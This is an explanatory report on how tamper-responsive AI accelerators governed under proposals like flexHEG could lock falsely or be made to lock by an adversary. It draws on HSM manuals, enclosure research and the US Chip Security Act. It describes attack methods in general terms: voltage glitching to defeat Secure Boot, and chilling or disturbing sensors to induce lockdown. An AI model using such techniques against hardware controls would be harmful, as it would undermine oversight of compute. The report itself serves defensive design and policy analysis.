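# False and Deliberately Triggered Lockdown of Tamper-Responsive AI Chips

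## What tamper-responsive AI chips are and how they lock

An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Developers of the most capable models need very large numbers of accelerators, and only a few companies supply them. This makes the hardware an attractive place to apply rules about AI, and some proposals would build the rules into it. The accelerator would sit in a sealed enclosure fitted with sensors, and a second processor inside would check how the owner uses the accelerator. If the sensors detected a possible break-in, the device would automatically carry out a tamper response, such as erasing its secret keys or burning out its own circuits.

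The same protections can stop a chip whose owner has broken no rule, for example when a backup battery runs flat, a temperature reading strays past its limit, or a network link fails on the day the chip needs a fresh permission to run. Lockdown is any state, reversible or permanent, in which a chip's own protections stop it from doing useful work. No operator has published field data from a fleet of governed accelerators, so we don't know how often lockdown would affect innocent owners or how easily an adversary could trigger it. The most similar devices with a long service record are hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-protected and store and use cryptographic keys, for example in banks. Figures for governed accelerators have so far been calculated or inferred from a design, while those from HSMs are measured, but on different hardware.

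### Guarding a chip from its owner

Unlike most security hardware, which protects its owner from outsiders, a governed accelerator must resist its owner, who can take it to a laboratory and may have a state's budget. Software rules alone won't stop such an owner. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a common attack on Secure Boot, which lets a device start only firmware (its low-level built-in code) with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the device checks the signature. If the device has no defence against such glitches, the altered firmware passes the check and runs. An attacker who extracts the chip's signing key gains even more, because they can use it to forge any statement about what the chip has been doing.

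Makers of cryptographic hardware have worked on this problem for decades. The US certification scheme FIPS 140 grades their physical defences, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with its top grade, level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. The two companies publish little about how their defences work, and Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers can probably get through even the best current enclosures. An enclosure for AI accelerators would also have to fit a different shape and release far more heat. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, all of which has to leave through the protected boundary.

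### The flexHEG design

The most detailed public proposal for doing so is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to their co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple. The British research funder ARIA commissioned the study. FlexHEG is meant to let companies and rival states make promises about AI development that others can check without seeing the models themselves, for example that a training run stayed below some total amount of computation. Its two main components are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

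The guarantee processor is an auxiliary processor that checks the accelerator's use against agreed rules. Ideally it sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. In its mildest form it only signs certificates, which the owner can show to whomever they choose. Petrie and colleagues would also let its firmware hold a set of rules and block work that violates them. The power to change those rules could rest with anyone from the owner alone to a quorum of states. They also suggest making updates compulsory, so that the processor blocks the accelerator from operating if it has not installed new firmware within some interval, say three months. A missed update could therefore stop a chip even if its enclosure is intact and its workload is legal.

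Petrie and Aarne consider several places to put this processor. It could be a block on the accelerator itself, a separate chip beside it, or a replacement for the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. They favour a layout they call an interlock, which is hard for an owner to bypass because the processor occupies the only path by which data reach the accelerator. This design implies that a fault in the interlock would also cut off a healthy accelerator. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them vote, as a guard against hidden backdoors. They note in passing that this may raise the risk of one compromised processor sabotaging the chip.

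The secure enclosure is the monitored physical boundary, which can surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators, a rack or, at the extreme, a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they do not need to fit closely around a particular chip, but a wrongful trip disables more hardware. One wrongful trip of an enclosure around Nvidia's NVL72 rack could disable 72 GPUs. Larger enclosures are also more likely to contain something that needs repair, and for security nobody should open an enclosure once it has closed. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the group can keep working after a few fail.

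The type of enclosure a chip needs depends on whom it has to deter. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces of a breach that an inspector can find later. It suits checks on past behaviour, where the concern is an owner who wants to cheat undetected, and it probably needs neither a battery nor a means of self-destruction. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to a breach immediately. Petrie and Aarne argue that promises about future use require this immediate response, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could otherwise cut away the guarantee processor and keep the accelerator.

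A physically unclonable function (PUF) falls between these two. It is a circuit that derives a secret key from small physical irregularities in the hardware, such as the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. Cutting the mesh changes these properties, so the circuit can no longer derive the key. A PUF needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne would therefore pair it with active sensors.

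Active sensing is the part most open to false alarms. The sensors might measure the capacitance or resistance of a conductor wound through the walls, or the way radio waves reflect inside the box. Others would detect radiation, laser light, voltage glitches, high or low temperatures, and rapid temperature changes. A battery keeps them running if the machine is unplugged. Petrie and Aarne propose using multiple sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker could not prevent it by disabling just one. This also means that one faulty sensor is enough to lock the chip.

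Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set them off remotely. A flexHEG chip would therefore have two independent ways of locking. The guarantee processor, which handles rules, updates and permissions and communicates with the outside world, can stop the chip without damaging it. The tamper response is local and may be irreversible. If the separation held, a hacker or hostile official who gained control of the guarantee processors could halt a fleet of chips but not destroy it.

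### Degrees of lockdown

Lockdowns differ mainly in who can undo them. The table below lists them in order, from those the device can undo itself to those nobody can undo. Only the last three rows correspond closely to mechanisms in the flexHEG papers. The two kinds of halt are ordinary engineering practice that a flexHEG design could adopt.

| Kind of lockdown | Typical cause | Who can undo it | What comes back |
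|---|---|---|---|
| Self-clearing halt | A reading leaves its limits and returns | The device | Everything but the interrupted work |
| Latched halt | An alarm that the device stores until reset | The operator | Everything, after an inspection |
| Expiry of permission | A renewal or compulsory update does not arrive | Whoever issues the permission | Everything, once valid permission arrives |
| Zeroization | The tamper response erases the keys | The manufacturer or another trusted party | The chip, with new keys; data only from copies elsewhere |
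| Physical destruction | The tamper response damages the circuits | Nobody | Parts outside the damage, and data stored elsewhere |

A self-clearing halt loses whatever the chip was computing and can hold up the other accelerators in the same training run. After a latched halt, the chip stays halted until a person clears it. Petrie and Aarne describe a related arrangement in which every accelerator frequently sends an "all OK" signal and staff investigate those that miss one. A chip that stopped signaling because of a bad cable would then look like a breached one until someone checked it.

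An AI chip can lock because its licence has expired, and the operator cannot fix this alone. A licence is a signed, limited permission to run that the chip must keep renewing, and a chip that stops when it cannot renew is called fail-closed. Such a chip can lock without any sensor misfiring. Its hardware is undamaged, and the outage lasts until the party that signs licences can get a new one to it.

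Zeroization, the deliberate erasure of a device's secret keys, is harder to classify. The circuits still work, but the chip can no longer sign certificates, decrypt its stored data or join an encrypted cluster whose members recognise one another by their keys. Whether it can still compute depends on what the keys protected. Discussing PUFs, Petrie and Aarne point out that destroying a key prevents further use only if the accelerator cannot run without something encrypted under that key, such as its firmware or its individual tuning values. They count this as a weakness, because a rogue employee who leaked the firmware once could unlock every chip of that type. After a false alarm, however, it would help the owner, since the manufacturer could presumably reload the firmware, issue new keys and return the chip to service.

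Policy may forbid restoring a zeroized chip even if engineers could do it in an afternoon. Petrie and Aarne want tamper events disclosed so that nobody keeps using an accelerator that an attacker may have altered. Before the chip can be restored, someone therefore has to show that the alarm was false, possibly without opening the enclosure, and if no one can, the lockdown could become permanent.

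Physical destruction leaves no such argument to have. Petrie and Aarne list three methods:

- Antifuses are tiny memory cells that start out disconnected and that a high voltage connects for good. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through the accelerator and make the chip depend on their pattern, so that triggering them en masse would leave it inoperable. This has to be part of the chip from the design stage.
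- Large capacitors could charge up during normal operation and, on an alarm, discharge into critical components at a voltage they cannot survive. This would suit retrofitting, as it needs no change to the accelerator's main die.
- Nanothermite, a material that reacts quickly and releases intense heat, could sit on the surface of the chip and ignite from a small electrical pulse. Petrie and Aarne regard this as the more experimental choice.

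The capacitor scheme keeps its means of destruction armed whenever the accelerator is working, so a fault in the trigger circuit could destroy the chip even if every sensor reading were correct. This too is an inference from the design. Petrie and Aarne report no trials of any of the three schemes on an accelerator.

### What makes a lockdown false

A false lockdown is a lockdown that happens without tampering or rule-breaking, whatever triggered it. An induced lockdown is a false lockdown that an adversary causes on purpose, for instance by chilling an enclosure enough to trip the temperature sensor that detects attacks, or by blocking the messages that renew a licence. The adversary is tampering in a sense, but the lockdown still counts as false because the owner has broken no rules and the adversary is trying only to trigger the chip's protections, not to get past them.

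A stoppage counts as a false lockdown only if the chip's protections caused it. An accelerator that stops because a memory module died has had an ordinary hardware failure. A dead battery is also a hardware fault, but if the tamper circuit responds by erasing the keys, the result is a false lockdown. The distinction matters for counting because a fleet with protective hardware would have false lockdowns in addition to its usual breakdowns.

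A lawful shutdown order also falls outside the definition. If the party entitled to stop a chip does so under rules the owner accepted, the chip is working as intended, even if the owner has committed no offence and loses a lot of money. If someone steals the signing key and uses it to order a shutdown, the result is an induced lockdown. Cases are harder to classify when the parties disagree about who was entitled to give the order, which is one reason the prospect of "kill switches" in exported chips is so contentious.

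Petrie and Aarne list "infrequent false positives" as number 19 of their 25 design goals, explaining that mistakes in tamper detection or in the checking of guarantees should be rare, to avoid disruption. They do not say how rare, although in the same set of goals they offer a rough guess at what cost increase would be a significant burden: 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations demand it, and 20% with high-level political backing. A later proposal, the chip security amendment before Congress in June 2026, calls for mechanisms that are reliable and feasible but also sets no tolerable error rate.

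Goal 19 is also too narrow, because a design could meet it as written and still lock many innocent chips. If a compulsory update fails to arrive, a chip could lock without any mistake in tamper detection, and arguably without one in guarantee checking, since the guarantee processor would have correctly detected that no update had come.

### What exists in December 2026

Much of the underlying technology is already on sale. HSMs with tamper response have been in use for years. Secure Boot is also in use and can already cause a mild false lockdown, because corrupted firmware fails the signature check just as hacked firmware would. Many Intel processors contain a management engine with anti-theft and feature-licensing functions. Some Nvidia accelerators offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and provides evidence of what software is running, although Petrie and Aarne noted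 in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In December 2025 Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nothing reported about it involves locking a chip.

As of April 2025, prototypes existed for only parts of flexHEG. One inferred what an accelerator was doing from high-resolution measurements of its power use. Another used radio to detect intrusion, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes. The complete system, with a guarantee processor and a tamper-responsive enclosure around a working accelerator, existed only as a design, as did the self-destruct mechanisms.

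That is unlikely to have changed much. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, but their own estimate for protections built into new chips is later. Adding the features to all leading designs might take one to four years, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts serious work. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the earliest date would be around the end of 2028. Retrofitted parts or new firmware could arrive sooner but would give weaker protection.

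### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act is the bill that comes closest to requiring tamper-responsive chips, though it grew out of a narrower concern about smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep evading the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The bill would require exporters to show that their chips have not been diverted.

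Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Sen. Jim Banks' website, reported in July that the Senate's package of amendments would include it. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. The Act was still not law on 18 November, when the latest account, Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), reported that negotiators were still at work and the final text was due in December.

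The text that Huizenga submitted for the House defence bill in June, House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), has the fullest recent wording. It would oblige the Secretary of Commerce to require, within a year, a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips that go abroad. The definition is loose, and the mechanism need not be inside the chip. Periodic on-site audits would qualify, as would attestations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. None of the listed mechanisms disables a chip, and chips inside the United States are exempt.

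The text does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing blocks operation outside a permitted area). It does not ban them either, and a later provision leaves some room for them. Within two years, Commerce would have to assess possible enhancements, including methods to prevent unauthorised use, and could then require those it found appropriate. Lawyers could dispute whether a licence check would qualify. The assessment would also have to estimate the cost of tampering with or disabling the chips on a large scale, which on a plain reading includes deliberately triggering their lockdown.

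Under this text, the final rule may require a report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it must first allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The chip keeps running throughout. An exporter would therefore have to explain a false alarm, whereas the same alarm in a tamper-responsive enclosure might leave the accelerator unusable.

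Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the present bill, plans another for the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, verified before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately described the present bill's tracking measures as feasible, while the industry association to which Nvidia belongs was calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Licensing would go further than tracking, since a chip whose licence could not be verified would presumably stay offline, whatever the reason.

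## False trips from batteries, temperature and voltage

A hardware security module can erase its keys because its coin cell battery ran down or because it got too cold in a delivery van. Banks and internet operators have dealt with this problem for decades, and the manufacturers' manuals describe which conditions trigger the tamper response and what the owner can do afterwards.

### From sensor to erased key

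In a tamper response, a sensor turns a physical condition into an electrical reading, and a circuit compares the reading with a threshold. If the reading is out of bounds, a latch stores the alarm and then triggers the circuit that erases the keys.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues) describes the sensor in an older IBM module. A flexible plastic envelope surrounds the whole circuit board and carries a printed mesh of conductive tracks on four layers, with gaps of at most 0.3 mm on the most sensitive layer. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance changes and the module erases its keys. Other sensors detect signs of tampering such as light inside the package.

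Without the latch, an alarm would clear as soon as the reading returned to normal, and an attacker who had broken in could close the module again and carry on. But because of the latch, a harmless disturbance lasting a fraction of a second can disable a module permanently or until somebody intervenes.

The module stores its keys in battery-backed memory, which holds data only while it has power, so the module can clear it almost instantly. Flash memory would keep the keys without a battery, but an attacker could then extract them while the device was switched off and its sensors had no power.

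### Why a flat battery counts as an attack

When the mains is off, the battery both preserves the keys and powers the sensors. If the keys could outlast the battery, an attacker would only have to unplug the module, wait for the battery to die and open the case with the sensors off. The designer therefore has to treat a dead battery as an attack. Battery-backed memory does this automatically, because it loses the keys as the voltage falls. An honest owner who leaves a module in storage for too long will also lose the keys.

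Immler and colleagues point out that the maker must arm the sensors at the factory, before the module ships, and that heat, cold and vibration in transit are often more extreme than anything the device will meet in service. This makes false alarms more likely in transit, so makers typically use priority shipping and insulated boxes with gel packs.

A battery also limits how well the sensors can measure. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that the tiny amount of power a backup battery can spare conflicts with sensitive measurement. A rough calculation supports them. Immler and colleagues' experimental battery-free cover uses about 0.6 watts for its measurements. Two large coin cells hold roughly 6 watt-hours, so they could run it for only about ten hours, assuming they could deliver the current at all. A battery that must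 last for years can support only much cruder checks.

### How three products respond

IBM's 4769, a card that plugs into a server, has the harshest response of the three products here. IBM (2021) warns in its installation manual that if a sensor trips "by tampering or accident", the card erases everything in its protected memory, including a factory-installed device key that it needs to operate. IBM offers no recovery, so the owner can never use the card again, even though its circuits are undamaged.

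Two lithium coin cells power the memory. The card gives a low-battery warning below 2.75 volts, and IBM considers the cells dead below 2.0 volts. IBM sells no kit for changing them. The owner takes the card out of the server and connects it by USB cable to a running machine, which powers the memory while the old cells are out. A loose cable during the swap or new cells fitted the wrong way round can erase the memory.

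The card's temperature limits depend on what the owner is doing with it:

| Situation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 5 °C | 40 °C |
| Storage | 1 °C | 60 °C |
| Shipping | −34 °C | 60 °C |

IBM recommends shipping a card in its original box, with the foam and bags of insulating gel, and gives the same advice for a card that will travel in an aircraft hold or sit in a parked car. A spare card in an unheated storeroom would be outside its temperature limits on a frosty night. IBM asks customers to stay within these limits, but the sensors do not necessarily trip at them, so a card may have some margin.

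Thales' Luna modules have a more graduated response. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, a mild excursion in temperature or voltage only logs a warning, which clears itself when the condition passes. A larger one halts the module, and by default its security officer must clear the alarm before anyone can use it again. The keys survive unless the owner has turned on a policy that decommissions the module after any tamper event. Opening the chassis or pulling out the card has the same effect as a large temperature excursion. However, a depleted or missing battery decommissions the module whatever the policy setting.

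The Luna PCIe HSM 7 encrypts its contents in layers, so it can deny access without destroying data, according to Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions*. A temperature or voltage alarm destroys the key to one layer, which the module can normally recover when it reboots. Decommissioning destroys the key to another layer, and the owner then has to restore everything from a backup.

Even a recoverable trip can be confusing at first. When a Luna card detects tampering, it resets its hardware, including its connection to the server, so the operator sees only a failed link and learns the cause after a reboot. In a data centre full of accelerators that behaved the same way, staff could easily mistake a false trip for a bad connector.

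A routine repair can cause a false trip in Entrust's nShield Connect XC and 5c, whose backup batteries are in the same removable tray as the fans. According to Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*, a technician who puts the unit on standby has no time limit for changing the tray. If the mains power is off, the technician has one hour to fit a new tray before the unit may register a tamper event. A tamper event returns the unit to its factory state, and the owner then needs backup data and a quorum of administrators' smart cards to recover the keys.

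Entrust has removed some other causes of false alarms. The fans and power supplies are outside the security boundary, so staff can replace them without triggering the tamper alarm. Movement and vibration do not activate the sensors. Entrust guarantees the batteries for at least three years, even if the unit stays in storage throughout.

These documents show which accidents cause a lockdown, but not how often those accidents happen. They also show that recovery from a lockdown depends largely on whom the maker trusts. Thales and Entrust can let customers restore their own keys because their modules protect the customer. A governed accelerator could not give its owner that power, so it would have to behave more like IBM's card unless a trusted third party carried out the recovery.

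### The batteries guarding the internet's root key

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's naming system, keeps the root key signing key in HSMs. Software uses signatures that trace back to this key to check that nobody has altered the records that translate names such as example.org into network addresses.

In March 2015, ICANN had four such modules, two on each coast of the United States, all in use since 2010. ICANN (2015) expected their sealed-in batteries to last ten years from manufacture, but the warranty covered only the first five years of use. Every unit reported its battery as good. ICANN still decided to replace the modules that year, because they had similar production dates and all four batteries might fail at around the same time. Redundant modules protect much less against such a shared failure than against the failure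 of one battery.

The manufacturer could have replaced the batteries only if ICANN sent the modules back, and ICANN did not want the key material to leave its secure facilities. Instead, it planned to buy four new modules with different manufacture dates and batteries from different production runs. It would run them in parallel with the old ones for a time, and staff would transfer the key during the formal ceremonies where ICANN normally uses it.

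Eight years later the manufacturer left the business. *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root key, reported that there would be no successor product and that the modules could not export the key to another maker's device. IANA began looking into buying spares and having existing units reconditioned with new batteries, to keep using the modules for at least five more years. A fleet of accelerators with sealed batteries would depend on its supplier in the same way.

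ICANN moved away from batteries when it chose a new model. The selection criteria in its *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* included the ability to keep the key during long storage without external power. ICANN looked for modules with the top FIPS 140 grade, Level 4, but also considered Level 3 if other controls could compensate. It picked a Thales Luna USB module that was then awaiting Level 3 certification.

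ICANN believed that Level 4 improves physical security mainly by adding active monitoring that can erase the keys even when the module is off. This monitoring needs constant power, and ICANN warned that long-life batteries "can be a single point of failure". It also reasoned that if intruders reached the modules, its response would be the same at either level.

This is good evidence that experienced operators find battery-backed protection burdensome, but it is a weaker precedent for AI chips. ICANN can give up some tamper response because it has safes, guarded buildings and a rule that at least three of seven appointed officers must take part before anyone uses the key. The enclosure of a governed accelerator would have to provide all of that protection itself.

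### Temperature and voltage under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, gives makers two ways to deal with abnormal temperature and voltage. One is environmental failure protection, in which circuits inside the module monitor both and either shut the module down or erase its keys when one leaves the normal range. The other is environmental failure testing, in which the maker shows that such conditions do not compromise the module's security. According to ICANN's comparison of the standards, Level 3 allows either method, but Level 4 requires environmental failure protection. The previous version, FIPS 140-2, allowed either even at Level 4.

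The top grade now requires live temperature and voltage sensors, which can trip falsely. It also lets a device respond by shutting down, so a hot room need not make the owner lose the keys. A standard for AI chips could allow the same response.

Some makers have chosen erasure anyway. Immler and colleagues compared two certifications of HP's Atalla module, one at Level 3 of the older standard and one at the higher Level 4. The only difference they could find was that the Level 4 version also erased its keys if the temperature left a certain range, which added a way to lose the keys by accident.

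Temperature ranges vary widely between devices. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) reports that one Atalla model registers tampering below −20 °C or above 100 °C. IBM specified its older 4765 card for operation only between 10 and 35 °C. An operating range differs from a trip range, but the customer has to plan around whichever one the maker publishes.

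### Setting a threshold

Every sensor reading contains some random noise, so the designer must decide how large a deviation should count as an attack. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the device trips when a reading is more than T away from its normal value. The chance that noise alone trips the device on any given reading is 2[1 − Φ(T/σ)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an attack shifts the reading by δ, the chance of missing it is approximately Φ((T − δ)/σ). Raising T makes false alarms rarer and missed attacks more common.

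Makers of commercial enclosures seldom publish the numbers needed to work this out, but Immler and colleagues published them for their battery-free cover, a flexible circuit board with two crossing layers of 16 electrodes each. A circuit measures tiny differences in capacitance (the ability to store charge) at 128 places, and one scan takes about 38 milliseconds. The noise in a single reading has a standard deviation of about 1.7 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad). Averaging ten readings cuts this to about 0.5 femtofarads, but a scan then takes 384 milliseconds.

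The table below uses these measurements to show how often noise alone would trip a cover that scanned continuously and raised the alarm after one bad value. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent between readings and follows a perfect bell curve.

| Threshold | Single readings: size of shift that trips | Single readings: false trips | Ten averaged: size of shift that trips | Ten averaged: false trips |
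|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 8.5 fF | 165 a day | 2.6 fF | 16 a day |
| 6σ | 10.2 fF | One every 2 days | 3.1 fF | One every 18 days |
| 7σ | 11.9 fF | One every 4 years | 3.6 fF | One every 37 years |
| 8σ | 13.6 fF | One every 7,600 years | 4.1 fF | One every 76,000 years |

The rates are high at 5σ because the cover takes nearly 300 million single readings a day, enough for even very unlikely events to happen. A small increase in the threshold reduces the rates sharply.

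Immler and colleagues treat a shift of about 6.6 femtofarads as a sign of damage. With single readings, a threshold low enough to catch this shift would trip falsely tens of thousands of times a day. If ten readings are averaged, a threshold of 7σ would catch it easily and almost never trip on noise. But the averaged scan takes over a third of a second, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the cover also has a faster check for cut or shorted electrodes. Requiring several sensors to agree would also reduce false alarms.

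Actual false-alarm rates would probably be higher than the table suggests. Electrical disturbances produce occasional large spikes that a bell curve does not predict, and one disturbance can affect many readings at once. Temperature also causes drift, which averaging cannot remove because every reading moves in the same direction.

Published estimates of that drift differ widely. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 and 60 °C and found a drift of less than 1.7 femtofarads after correction, in a group of readings they considered representative. Garb and colleagues looked at the same data for all 128 points. At 60 °C, most readings had moved by up to about 9 femtofarads, and the largest shift was about 20. Both figures exceed the 6.6 femtofarads that is supposed to indicate damage, so at a single point a hot cover can look like a drilled one.

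The overall pattern of readings is more informative. A drill hole cuts particular electrodes, which disturbs whole rows and columns of readings. In Garb and colleagues' data, drilling widened the spread of readings by nearly four times as much as heating did. A detector that checked for this pattern could tolerate more heat, but it would need more computation and power than a simple threshold.

### Enclosures without a battery

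*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring enclosures based on physically unclonable functions, which need no battery because they rebuild their key at each startup instead of storing it.

In the cover built by Immler and colleagues, the factory takes the 128 measurements and assigns each to one of several bands. The sequence of bands provides the key. The device stores some correction data but not the key. At every start it measures the cover again, corrects small errors, rebuilds the key and uses it to unlock its other secrets. If someone has drilled through the cover, too many measurements fall in the wrong band and the device cannot rebuild the key. Once the device is running, the same electrodes monitor the cover continuously, on mains power.

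A device like this has no battery to run down, so it can sit in a warehouse for years. It can still lock falsely if it fails to rebuild the key from an intact cover. Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers at room temperature and found an average error rate of at most 0.1% for each of the 128 values. At 0.1%, about 12% of starts would include at least one wrong value. The device therefore needs an error-correcting code, which can recover the right key from slightly wrong measurements.

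The error-correcting code may also repair the effects of an attack. In the temperature tests, typically no more than three to five values went wrong, whereas an unrepaired 0.3 mm hole would spoil at least 23. But when the researchers drilled a hole of that size at a carefully chosen spot and repaired the cut tracks, only 8 values changed. A code that tolerated five errors would still reject this cover, but one that tolerated eight, to allow for a hotter data centre, would accept it. Even then, a separate measurement of absolute capacitance would have detected the repaired hole.

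Garb and colleagues designed a code to correct the effects of temperature but not those of drilling. In simulations based on the measured data, the device failed to rebuild its key between 1 and 7 times per million attempts at 20 °C, depending on the version. At those rates, a chip that restarted once a day would fail about once every 400 to 2,700 years. The design is meant to work from 5 to 35 °C, but the published failure rates do not cover the ends of that range.

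Greater reliability reduced security. In one version, when the researchers accepted parts of the measurement with error rates of up to 5%, an attacker who had drilled through the cover would still face 163 bits of uncertainty about the key. When they kept only the parts with error rates below one in a million, this fell to 98 bits. Each bit doubles the number of guesses, so searching 98 bits is still far beyond anyone's ability, but a designer who kept giving up security for reliability would eventually leave a key that an attacker could guess.

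Designers choose separately how a device responds to a failed rebuild. In the scheme that Garb and colleagues describe, failure triggers an alarm and erasure. A device could instead measure again, since the noise will be different the second time. That would help with random errors but not with a cover that was too hot or had changed permanently.

Ageing is the most likely cause of permanent change. Immler and colleagues repeatedly dried their covers at 110 °C and then exposed them to 90 °C and 85% humidity. Most readings returned to within 0.4 femtofarads of their original values. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which would be glued down in a finished product but were not in this test. The researchers did not age the measuring circuit, so the test gives little evidence about how the electronics would drift over several years.

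Their remedy for ageing is to re-enrol the device in the field by repeating the factory measurement and creating new correction data. On a governed accelerator, anyone who could do this could also register a damaged enclosure as healthy, so the owner could not be allowed to do it alone.

### Moving the sensors to an accelerator

IBM's card draws at most about 23 watts. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about 50 times as much, which makes temperature a much less reliable sign of an attack. If cooling stopped, 23 watts would warm half a kilogram of copper by about 7 °C a minute, while 1,200 watts would warm it by about 6 °C a second. An accelerator's ordinary thermal protection should cut the power before the chip gets dangerously hot. A sensible designer would set the tamper threshold well above that cutoff temperature, so that a failed pump would shut the chip down without erasing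 its key.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest limiting how fast the temperature may change. That limit would be harder to set, because an accelerator heats up quickly whenever a large job starts and cools quickly when it ends. The continuous monitoring in Immler and colleagues' cover has a related weakness. It compares each reading with one taken at power-up, so if a chip started cold and then ran at full load, the readings could drift far from that reference without anyone touching the chip.

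Battery-free enclosures would face the same problem at start-up. An accelerator restarts hot after a crash and cold after a week's maintenance, and it has to rebuild exactly the same key both times. The interior of an enclosure around a 1,200-watt chip could easily exceed the 35 °C upper limit of the code that Garb and colleagues designed. This is an inference from the designs, since neither group tested its cover around anything like an accelerator.

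The cooling system also has to cross the protected boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest several arrangements:

- A very thin, heat-conducting enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooling plate.
- Air could flow through a metal-coated foam that blocks any direct line of sight, while radio sensors check the foam's shape.
- Coolant pipes could pass through the wall, perhaps with a similar barrier inside them.
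- Coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Each cooling design could introduce new false alarms. Dust or a coolant leak, for example, might change the foam's radio response. The closed loop looks least likely to cause them because nothing from outside flows through the sensors, but a pump inside the enclosure would be very hard to repair.

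Voltage sensors would have to tolerate large, fast changes in power. During training, thousands of accelerators compute at the same time and then wait for data from one another, so their power use rises and falls together. At a supply of about 1 volt, 1,200 watts means a current of 1,200 amps, and a resistance of just 50 millionths of an ohm would lower the voltage by 6%. Regulators correct most of this drop, but not instantly. A glitch attack also looks like a brief dip in voltage. If the threshold were slightly too tight, one power swing could trip many chips in a cluster at once.

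Transporting a rack of AI chips would be more awkward than transporting an HSM. Insulated boxes and gel packs are practical for a card 17 cm long, but a rack of 72 GPUs would need temperature-controlled freight or sensors that tolerate any conditions in a lorry or aircraft hold. The maker could leave the sensors off until the rack arrived, but a smuggler or spy could then open it on the way. A battery-free enclosure would remove the risk of battery failure in transit, and the maker could have the recipients enrol the rack again on arrival if it trusted them.

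Data-centre technicians also handle accelerators far more often than banks handle their HSMs. They move cards, change hoses and replace power supplies, and Luna modules treat some comparable actions as tampering. Entrust's solution of keeping parts with a limited life outside the boundary seems the better model, but it is hardest to apply to the battery. Petrie and Aarne would allow the battery to be inside the enclosure, where nobody can replace it without opening the box, or outside, where anyone who can reach it can remove it.

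A sealed battery might last through an accelerator's first few years of use. The figures from ICANN and Entrust suggest a battery life of three to ten years, and many accelerators may drop out of frontier use within about four years of a successor's launch. A machine on mains power may use its battery very little, so the chips most at risk would be those that spend a long time unplugged, such as warehouse spares, and older ones that their first owners have sold.

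## Setting off tamper sensors on purpose

Most of the conditions that trigger a lockdown by accident can also be created on purpose. A module that erases its keys when it gets too cold in a delivery van will also erase them if somebody chills it deliberately. Causing a lockdown is much easier than stealing a key, because a thief has to get past every sensor without damaging the circuits that hold the key, whereas a saboteur has to trip only one sensor, can choose the most sensitive, and doesn't need to keep the chip intact.

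In a simple model, a device has n independent sensors, any one of which can trigger the tamper response. If each sensor misses the thief with probability m, the thief succeeds with probability mⁿ. If a crude disturbance trips each sensor with probability p, the saboteur succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With m at 50% and p at 10%, going from one sensor to ten cuts the thief's chance from 50% to 0.1% and raises the saboteur's from 10% to 65%.

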